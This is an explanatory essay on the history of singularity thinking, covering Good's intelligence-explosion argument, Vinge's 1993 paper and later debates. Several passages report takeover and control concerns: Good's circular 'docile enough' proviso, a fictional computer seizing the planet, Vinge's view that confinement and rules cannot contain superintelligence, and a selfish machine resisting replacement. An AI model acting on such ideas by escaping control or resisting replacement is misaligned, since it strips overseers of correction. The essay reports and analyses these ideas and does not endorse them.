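# The history of academic work on the technological singularity, from Vinge's 1993 essay to the university programmes of the 2010s

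## What is the technological singularity, and who wrote about it before 1993?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point that greater-than-human intelligence would bring about, and beyond which present ways of predicting the future would fail. That intelligence might belong to a machine, or to people who had used computers, networks or biology to raise their own abilities, a process called intelligence amplification. Either way, the result would be a superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The best-known route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines. The British statistician I. J. Good used that phrase in print in 1965, and the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to greater-than-human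 intelligence in the early 1980s.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which some quantity becomes infinite or undefined. At the centre of a black hole, the equations give an infinite density. The event horizon is a boundary around that centre that light cannot escape, so an outside observer can learn nothing about events inside it. In writing about technology, some authors use the word to mean a growth curve that rises towards infinity, and others use it to mean a future that nobody living before it can foresee.

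### Three meanings and three shared features

Those two claims are different, but by the 2000s people were using the word "singularity" for both of them and for Good's intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) tried to distinguish the three ideas in a short post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI research group he had founded. He described three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

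The Accelerating Change school holds that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but that change speeds up because technology helps to build more technology. In the strong form, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which a forecaster can read off roughly when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky put the inventor Ray Kurzweil in this school. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky credited to Vinge, holds that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that the future will become different in kind once something smarter produces that progress. In the strong form, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, since to know where a chess computer will move you would have to play as well as it does. The Intelligence Explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology,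 so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

The core claims support each other, but the strong ones contradict each other. For example, someone might forecast 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong Event Horizon claim rules out any such forecast, while the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that this one is far too slow, because the thinking behind further progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Evidence for one claim may also be weak evidence for another. We can learn little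 about whether a machine could redesign itself from decades of smoothly falling computing costs.

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at a London think tank called the Sapience Project, looked for common ground instead. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), he concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration in some quantity, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence. This summary is useful, but it fits so many accounts partly because its terms are broad. The accelerating quantity may be intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, and the discontinuity may take a few hours or several decades. It is also possible to accept some of the features without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but considers the next step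 no more momentous than earlier leaps of cosmic evolution.

Eden also warned that accounts of the singularity based on machine intelligence tend to describe a threat to human existence, while those based on intelligence amplification tend to describe an end to disease, ageing and hunger. He blamed much of the confusion in public debate on using the word "singularity" for both.

### A remark in an obituary

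The idea that machines might surpass their makers is about as old as the electronic computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than we do. Turing added that even if we could still turn off the power at strategic moments, we should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. John W. Campbell's magazine story "The Last Evolution", about machines that improve themselves, had appeared even earlier, in 1932.

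The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it made to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue". Ulam gave the idea only one sentence.

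Many later works rely on Ulam's paraphrase, and Eden treats it as von Neumann's canonical definition. It is not quite reliable enough for that, because Ulam was writing from memory and did not say whether he or von Neumann came up with the phrase. Ulam (1957) also told Robert Oppenheimer, the director of von Neumann's institute at Princeton, in a letter that he had written the draft in haste to meet a deadline.

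Eden's derivation of "singularity" from black holes rather than mathematics is right for Vinge but probably wrong for the 1958 sentence. The phrase used there, "essential singularity", is a standard term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Near such a point a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, finite or infinite. One page later, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of projecting history forward as "a sort of analytic continuation", a term from the same field for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. That procedure breaks down at a singularity. Ulam may or may not have intended the link.

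The sentence has two of Eden's three features, acceleration and discontinuity, but does not mention superintelligence. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, Vinge likewise said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", because Vinge saw the creation of something smarter than human as the fundamental cause.

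### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good supplied that cause. He was a Cambridge mathematician and served as Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men talked there about intelligent machines and automatic chess players. Good later held posts at Manchester and Oxford, and in 1967 he took a chair of statistics at Virginia Tech.

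Good returned to the idea several times before the paper that made it famous. In a 1959 lecture for IBM, which Stafforini quotes on his website, Good said that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so he said the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) gave a fuller version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, reasoning that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one to match a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and ask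 it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

The 1965 paper grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of it concerns the brain. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, announced in his opening summary that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons combine. The argument about the explosion takes up one paragraph, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

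1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

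Step 1 defines an ultraintelligent machine but does not show that anyone can build one, and Good's case that people could was thin. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied, in a passage Barrat quotes, that if people could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He had been more cautious in 1962, when he conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the explosion would have to come from specially bred men and women. Even then, he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed.

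Step 3 is a fairly safe assumption. If the first machine is the best that humans can design, and it is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to design a better machine, as long as one is physically possible. It also has to be willing to do so. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

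Good's argument depends most on step 4, which he supports only with the word "unquestionably". Whether an explosion follows depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If each one leads to *k* more of the same size, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. With *k* at one half, the total never exceeds 2, but with *k* at 1.1, the first fifty terms already add up to more than 1,100. Good gave no reason to think that *k* is above one or that each round would be quick. An editor of the 1962 volume had already raised the doubt in a bracketed note to Good's chapter, saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a mathematical model of this kind of feedback in 1985, but decades after Good's paper, Yudkowsky still wrote in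 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that there had been very little attempt to treat the thesis formally. He named the returns on reinvested intelligence, which here means the size of *k*, as the key issue.

The proviso in step 5, which people often drop when they quote the paragraph, is circular. The machine is supposed to explain how to control it, but its owners can trust the explanation only if the machine is already docile enough. Good did not say how they would get such a machine, and he later lost confidence on this point. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should perhaps be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

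The paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a technical annual, and drew little attention for years, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*, an online profile. That fits Good's own complaint, in the same famous paragraph, that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. His forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before 2000, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, did not help the paper's reception.

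### Vinge and the story nobody could write

In 1962 Good joked that an American and a Russian machine might meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, as a route to world government. Novelists took up the subject too. In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, the two superpowers race to build superintelligent computers. According to Muehlhauser's (2012) summary of the plot, one of the computers improves itself enough to take control of the planet.

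Vinge published his own first treatment in the same year, while he was an undergraduate. He received a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (Vinge, 1993) lists him as associate professor of mathematical sciences at San Diego State University, where he had moved into computer science in the mid-1970s. He came to the singularity through the idea of intelligence amplification. "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that he had planned a human hero too, until his younger sister told him that apart from the chimpanzee the story sounded pretty dull. He decided that the important story, about the first amplified human, could wait until he was famous.

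Vinge never wrote it. When he tried something similar, Campbell, by then the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recounts this in an author's note, and the online entry *Vinge law* reproduces part of that note. He wrote that he had attempted a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

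Writers of hard science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science, found it difficult to avoid the question of what follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. An economist or an engineer can end a projection before that point, but a novelist has to decide what characters living after it want and say to each other, and no novelist can think the thoughts of a mind far greater than their own. Campbell's advice, as Vinge understood it, was to keep supermen offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. Vinge kept them offstage in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), where a handful of people find that the rest of humanity has vanished and do not know why.

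Vinge used "singularity" as a name for the problem in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 2008 interview published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he met there, agreed with everything except the word. The first printed version was a 711-word column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. In its central passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge wrote that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history will then pass a point we can see into no better than "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He thought this prospect already troubled a number of science-fiction writers, because it ruled out any realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead,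 he wrote, an author now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge's 1993 essay added a date for the event, a list of the ways it might come about and a reply to doubters, none of which appear in the column. In the meantime, the word spread without his argument about greater-than-human intelligence. In a story by Marc Stiegler, printed in *Analog* in April 1989, a character credits Vinge and explains Singularity only as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms everyone.

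## What did Vernor Vinge argue in 1993?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote the paper for Vision-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute ran in March 1993.

### The symposium and the paper

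Vision-21 began as a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at the Lewis centre who felt that everyday engineering left too little room for ideas about the far future. According to the foreword to the symposium's proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers invited keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two fields. Vinge qualified because he was a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote novels. The other speakers were Hans Moravec, the roboticist he had met in 1982; Carol Stoker, who worked on remote-controlled exploration of Mars; and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality. The contributed papers ranged from a rocket engine simulator to a plan for colonising the Milky Way.

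The paper had the academic standing of an invited talk. In the call for papers, *Announcement and CFP*, Schilling (1992) asked other contributors for a one-page abstract and welcomed work that "may be considered unconventional or visionary". Neither the call nor the foreword mentions any refereeing of the keynote papers. Vinge thanked two colleagues for discussing a draft and mentioned some "informal reviewers". Of his thirty numbered sources, nine are works of fiction, and one is a request for help tracing something he remembered I. J. Good saying. The paper contains no data, model or experiment of its own, so it is best read as an essay with references. But it carried a NASA report number, and Vinge let anyone copy or translate it as long as they kept it whole.

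A second version reached a wider public. Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, asked Vinge for an article for the Summer 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, which Brand was guest-editing. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, and his revision of it appeared in the Winter issue. In his introduction to *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), Brand wrote that he knew of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction, and added "as well it should".

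### From faster computers to superhuman intelligence

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
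- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but the routes are not independent. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In comments he added in 2003, included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he said that the fourth does too, indirectly. If hardware stalled, all four routes would become less likely together. The chance that at least one succeeds therefore can't be calculated as if they were independent, which would give 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, if each had an even chance.

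Vinge also based his predicted date on hardware. Citing Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for several decades, and he concluded from this trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that range has four years left.

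This is the best-supported step in the essay, but the trend supports less than Vinge drew from it. If we know how much processing the brain does, we can estimate from the trend in computing power roughly when a machine will match it, but not when anyone will know how to program that machine. Vinge partly conceded this when he predicted that the software would take many false starts, and that self-aware machines would therefore arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The hardware trend therefore gives something like an earliest date, and the delay after it is a guess. In the NASA text Vinge based his forecast "largely" on the trend, but he dropped that word in the magazine version.

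Like Good, Vinge treated the step from human-level to superhuman machines as obvious. He gave it one sentence, writing that if human equivalence is possible, there is "little doubt" that people can build something more intelligent shortly afterwards.

Vinge also explained why he expected progress to speed up then. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, because they can test a change only by living or dying with it. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads and reject a bad idea before acting on it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine that ran such mental simulations even faster would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. It could also use its speed to create something more intelligent than itself, which would then need less time to create its own successor.

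Human thought did outpace natural selection, which gives the comparison some support, but this shows only that such a jump has happened once. The comparison also leaves out work that can't be done by thought alone. A faster thinker still has to wait for a drug trial to finish or a chip factory to be built, and a simulation is only as good as the knowledge that goes into it. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" about what would happen after the event.

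Vinge left open how fast the singularity would unfold. In 1993 he wrote that it might come "in the blink of an eye", and cited Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which the major changes happen within hours. By 2003 he distinguished a hard takeoff, which takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff but could do very little about a hard one, especially if it resulted from an arms race between two countries.

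Some of Vinge's claims about the years before the singularity are easier to check. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. He also expected radical ideas to spread faster. He said that new ideas took decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing, but only about eighteen months by 1993, although he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

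### Why nobody would stop

Vinge did not think that governments could prevent this, even if they all understood the threat and were terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. In the panel discussion that NASA printed with the papers, Stoker asked whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business. Krueger answered that there was a competition "to get to this place you don't want to go", and began to say what would happen if you didn't get there first, but did not finish the sentence.

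Vinge described the incentive accurately. Each competitor might prefer that everyone hold back, and still gain by going ahead alone. But this incentive alone does not establish his conclusion that if the singularity can happen, "it will". He did not examine any historical case in which governments had tried to restrain a technology, or ask whether inspections or treaties could change what each side stands to gain. The only source he cited for the effect of a ban was Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where the law forbids machines in the likeness of the human mind.

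### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superintelligence. A weakly superhuman mind would be like ours but faster. At a million times human speed, Vinge's example, it would live through a year of thought about every 32 seconds. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind, and speed alone would not produce it. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". He also argued that neither physical confinement nor built-in rules were a practical way to keep a superhuman mind safe.

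Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity. He described strongly superhuman minds that communicate much faster than speech allows and can copy and merge parts of themselves. Even a person who lived forever would have to change beyond recognition, he argued, because a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. A mind that did grow might eventually feel little kinship with its earlier self. He thought humanity might become physically extinct, and that this was perhaps not the worst possibility. He also imagined human-level minds working as components of larger ones, with some of the components so single-minded that we would now put them in a mental hospital. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas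 of good and evil.

Vinge's hardware trend and his comparison with natural selection are both about speed, so at best they support weak superhumanity, but his claim that nobody can foresee what follows depends on the strong kind. Vinge (2007) restated that claim in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, writing that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". The dog example shows that the two kinds differ, but gives no reason to think that faster hardware leads from the weak kind to the strong.

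An audience member at Westlake made much the same objection, saying that the first adding machine was already faster than a human at one task and that the panel was still talking about speed, not intelligence. Moravec replied that the difference stops mattering once there is a practical test. If the test is chess, a machine can pass it by being faster, remembering more positions or searching more cleverly, and a search can also discover the clever methods. This argument works for tasks with a clear score. Geoffrey Landis, the moderator, gave the example of Einstein, whose discovery of relativity would have been just as impressive if it had taken him fifty years.

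### Work for computer science departments

About a third of the paper is a research programme. Most people who imagined superhuman intelligence had an AI project in mind, but Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably much easier, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He did not want less money for AI. He wanted researchers to see that work on networks and interfaces was just as profound, and he proposed several projects, which the version that NASA printed gives in full:

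- **Joint problem-solving.** Programs for searching huge spaces of possible solutions would display the search to a person, whose intuition could steer it.
- **Art.** Artists and graphics software would work as partners, instead of the software only saving labour.
- **Chess.** Tournaments would admit teams of a human and a computer.
- **Mobile access.** People would reach computers and networks without having to sit at a desk.
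- **Decision support.** The user would guide the program as much as the program advised the user.
- **Group work.** Software on a local network would help a team to perform better than its members, partly by keeping expertise apart from egos.
- **The internet.** Researchers would treat it as a combined human and machine tool. Vinge thought it was progressing fastest of all and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

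He wrote that all of this could be done "within the context of contemporary computer science departments". He also listed projects that needed biology. A link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but would need a vast number of precisely placed electrodes. His most radical proposal was to give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures, in the hope of eventually producing animals with new senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

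These proposals are the most practical part of the essay, and they are useful whether or not a singularity ever comes. At a workshop after the talk, the sculptor Rob Fisher told Vinge about his use of computer modelling as an example of human-computer partnership. Others discussed whether the internet would divide those who had access from those who did not. On the chess proposal, Vinge noted in his 2003 comments that the grandmaster Garry Kasparov had since developed matches between computer-assisted players.

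Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer path, but he admitted that he could not show this. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

### How Vinge could have been wrong

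Vinge tried to imagine what people would see if no singularity were coming. He mentioned the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had both argued against thinking machines, but wrote more about a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation had held in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that minds could run on something other than biology, but disagreed about how much computing the brain does. One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that machines would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case the brain might be ten billion times as powerful as the machines.

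The date depends heavily on where in that range the true figure lies. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap would close in about fifteen years and a ten-billionfold gap in about fifty. Counting from 1992, machines would match the brain in about 2007 in the first case and about 2042 in the second, which is already past Vinge's range of dates.

Vinge thought that if the pessimistic figure was right, the singularity might never come. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and if machines could not take over enough of that work, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He expected such a period to look like a golden age, and also to be the end of progress.

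Ten years later Vinge decided that he had missed the strongest objection, that people might never learn to write the software for a superhuman mind, even with enough hardware. He half-jokingly proposed Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so software would improve by the same amount each year instead of accelerating. Vinge gave no data for the law. He advised readers to watch how large software projects fared and how well engineers could apply ideas from biology to massively parallel systems.

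Vinge continued to explore these alternatives. In one scenario from his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), hardware progress levels off and programmers must choose between searching through old code and rewriting what already exists. His 2007 talk was entirely about futures without a singularity, but Brand reports in *Non-Singularity scenarios* that Vinge opened it by saying he still thought a singularity in the next few decades was the most likely outcome.

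### The charge of faith

Some critics saw the essay as religion presented as science fiction. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, an article from about 2014, calls the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative" and compares Vinge's use of Bear's story to a prophet quoting scripture. Its main objection is that writers skip over the moment when the machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's own novella "True Names" (1981), the first self-aware computer system grows by accident out of a forgotten security program, which he explains in a few paragraphs at the end. The article also cites earlier predictions that failed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years. The article argues that Vinge repeated their mistake of thinking that enough processing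 power would produce intelligence, when nobody understood how the brain produces it.

The complaint about the missing moment is fair, because Vinge never described a mechanism. In the essay, too, networks "wake up", and the researchers who trigger the change may be as surprised as everyone else. The charge of faith is weaker. In the body of the paper, Vinge presented the forecast as something he believed, gave a range of dates in answer to Platt's point about earlier claims, and described what people would see if he was wrong. His abstract is less cautious and states that the technology will exist within thirty years, by 2023. Popular Science gives his forecast as 2023, or 2030 "at the absolute latest", and speaks of near-term certainty. His argument isn't wrong just because he was a novelist. He cited fiction mostly to illustrate what might happen, and based the forecast itself on a real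 trend in hardware.

Vinge had already addressed the problem of not understanding the brain on the panel in Westlake. Landis asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that it could not, if "design" meant understanding the result as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But he said the builders of the largest computer systems were already letting their tools produce partial solutions, keeping what worked and doing more of it, without understanding every step. He added that parents do not understand the children they make either. Moravec agreed, and said that the best robot programs now had several thousand adjustable settings, which another program tuned until performance stopped improving.

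Popular Science also quotes the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who argued that AI was not heading towards general intelligence. His examples were IBM's chess computer, which could do nothing else, and its quiz-show champion, which could not play chess. He was right about both machines, but developers have since used Moravec's method on a vastly larger scale to train single models that can write, program and do mathematics.

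In a talk reported by the Long Now Foundation (2004), Bruce Sterling, another science-fiction writer, treated runaway technology both as a real threat and as "a fond fantasy worth cruel dismemberment".

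## Who took up the idea between 1993 and 2005?

Transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, discussed Vinge's essay the most in the 1990s. Many belonged to a loose group called the Extropians. Two philosophy students in Los Angeles, who wrote as Max More and Tom Morrow, had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. Several regular contributors had academic training, but they rarely wrote about the singularity in their fields' journals.

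In March 1998 Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student of philosophy in London, announced the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism* on the movement's mailing list (Bostrom 1998, *ANNOUNCEMENT*). The first volume included a paper by Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. The journal later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

### Hanson's discussion of 1998

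Robin Hanson, who had a doctorate in social science and a health policy fellowship at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test anything. As he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he asked 34 people in 1998 to comment only on Vinge's version. His invitation to the mailing list, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998), gives a limit of 1,500 words each. Thirteen people wrote, Vinge replied to all of them, and anyone could join a debate on the mailing list from 6 to 20 September. The contributors included More, Bostrom, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen and three science-fiction writers, including Gregory Benford, who was also a professor of physics. Hanson also invited I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Moravec and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, but they did not write.

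Most people Vinge met doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. He noticed that the commentators mostly accepted that this was possible, but objected to his claim that nobody could know what would come afterwards.

Bostrom pointed out that Vinge combined three claims: that change would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the future would become unpredictable. The third could be false even if the first two were true. If the third were true, he added, people would have no reason to try to steer the singularity, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. He also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that its makers' values would be a good guide to what it did there.

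Hanson criticised Vinge's comparison of humans facing superhumans to goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot think in abstractions at all. People can, so they could understand a good deal about a greater mind if someone explained it to them. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, compared humans and superhumans to computers with different amounts of memory, and wrote that a real difference in kind would be the one between any computer and a wristwatch.

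Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still felt that superhumans would be unknowable, but he defended a milder claim, that progress after their arrival would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He described a superhuman whose conscious mind was no deeper than a person's, but which had extraordinarily good intuition because so much more was going on beneath it. Hanson wrote on the list that he found it hard to object to the new wording. The milder claim is more plausible but much weaker, because it allows forecasts beyond the singularity, though less reliable ones.

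The second dispute was about speed. Hanson described an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter, finishing each round faster because it is smarter. If the first round takes a year and the task never gets harder, the rounds take 1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … years, or 101 years in total. The engineer's intelligence would therefore pass every finite level within that time. But if each round is also 1% harder than the last, every round takes a full year, and intelligence grows by a steady 1% a year. Hanson thought the second case more realistic, because people make the easy improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century without accelerating, and computers had made chip engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law.

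Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that superhuman minds would change everything within days or weeks, because they would still have to run experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. Businesses had likewise used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible.

On the question of speed, Vinge relied on his 1993 argument about faster simulations. Hanson replied that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that a century of faster calculating machines had hardly accelerated progress. The programmer Hal Finney suggested that computers had so far done too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy, and their power kept growing at its current rate, output might double only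 every two years or so. That would be far faster than any economy has ever grown, but perhaps still slower than Vinge had in mind. Hanson's evidence counts against a simple link between processor speed and progress, but it is less useful for judging what happens once machines do the research themselves, because people were in charge of the research in all of his cases.

In his reply to More, Vinge had already set out his rule about lagging software (Murphy's Counterpoint) and advised watching whether engineers borrowed methods from biology. If they did, he wrote, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. This was a good test. Since about 2012, developers have built the leading AI systems from artificial neural networks, which they train on examples instead of programming line by line.

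Hanson told the list he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people", but he did not get the focused debate he wanted. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, and that his own question was about "*Earth's* Singularity". Vinge then wrote that his concept left the form of the post-human world completely open. On 16 September Hanson gave up. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman intelligence, and was not willing to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. Most of the main contributions reappeared fifteen years later in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*.

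### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky was eighteen and had no degree when he wrote his contribution. He declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction. He expected a superintelligence to work out what is truly good better than people can, and he thought it dangerous to give one arbitrary goals. Bostrom took the opposite view in the same exchange. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. Vinge admitted that Yudkowsky's vision moved him, but warned that many successful ideologies had also included the claim that something was both good and inevitable.

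In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to bring about superintelligence sooner. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence might well be hostile or indifferent to people, and the institute turned to making one safe. It had no university backing and relied on donations.

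### How many operations per second is a brain?

Vinge had based his dates on Moravec's claim that computers would soon match the brain, so it mattered how anyone could measure a brain in computer terms. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. His calculation had three steps:

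1. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

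The doubtful step is the last one, in which Moravec scaled up by volume. By his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only a thousand times as many, so scaling by neurons would have given 10¹² instructions per second, a hundred times less. He offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check. It had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a whole brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the comparison is a weak test of his estimate.

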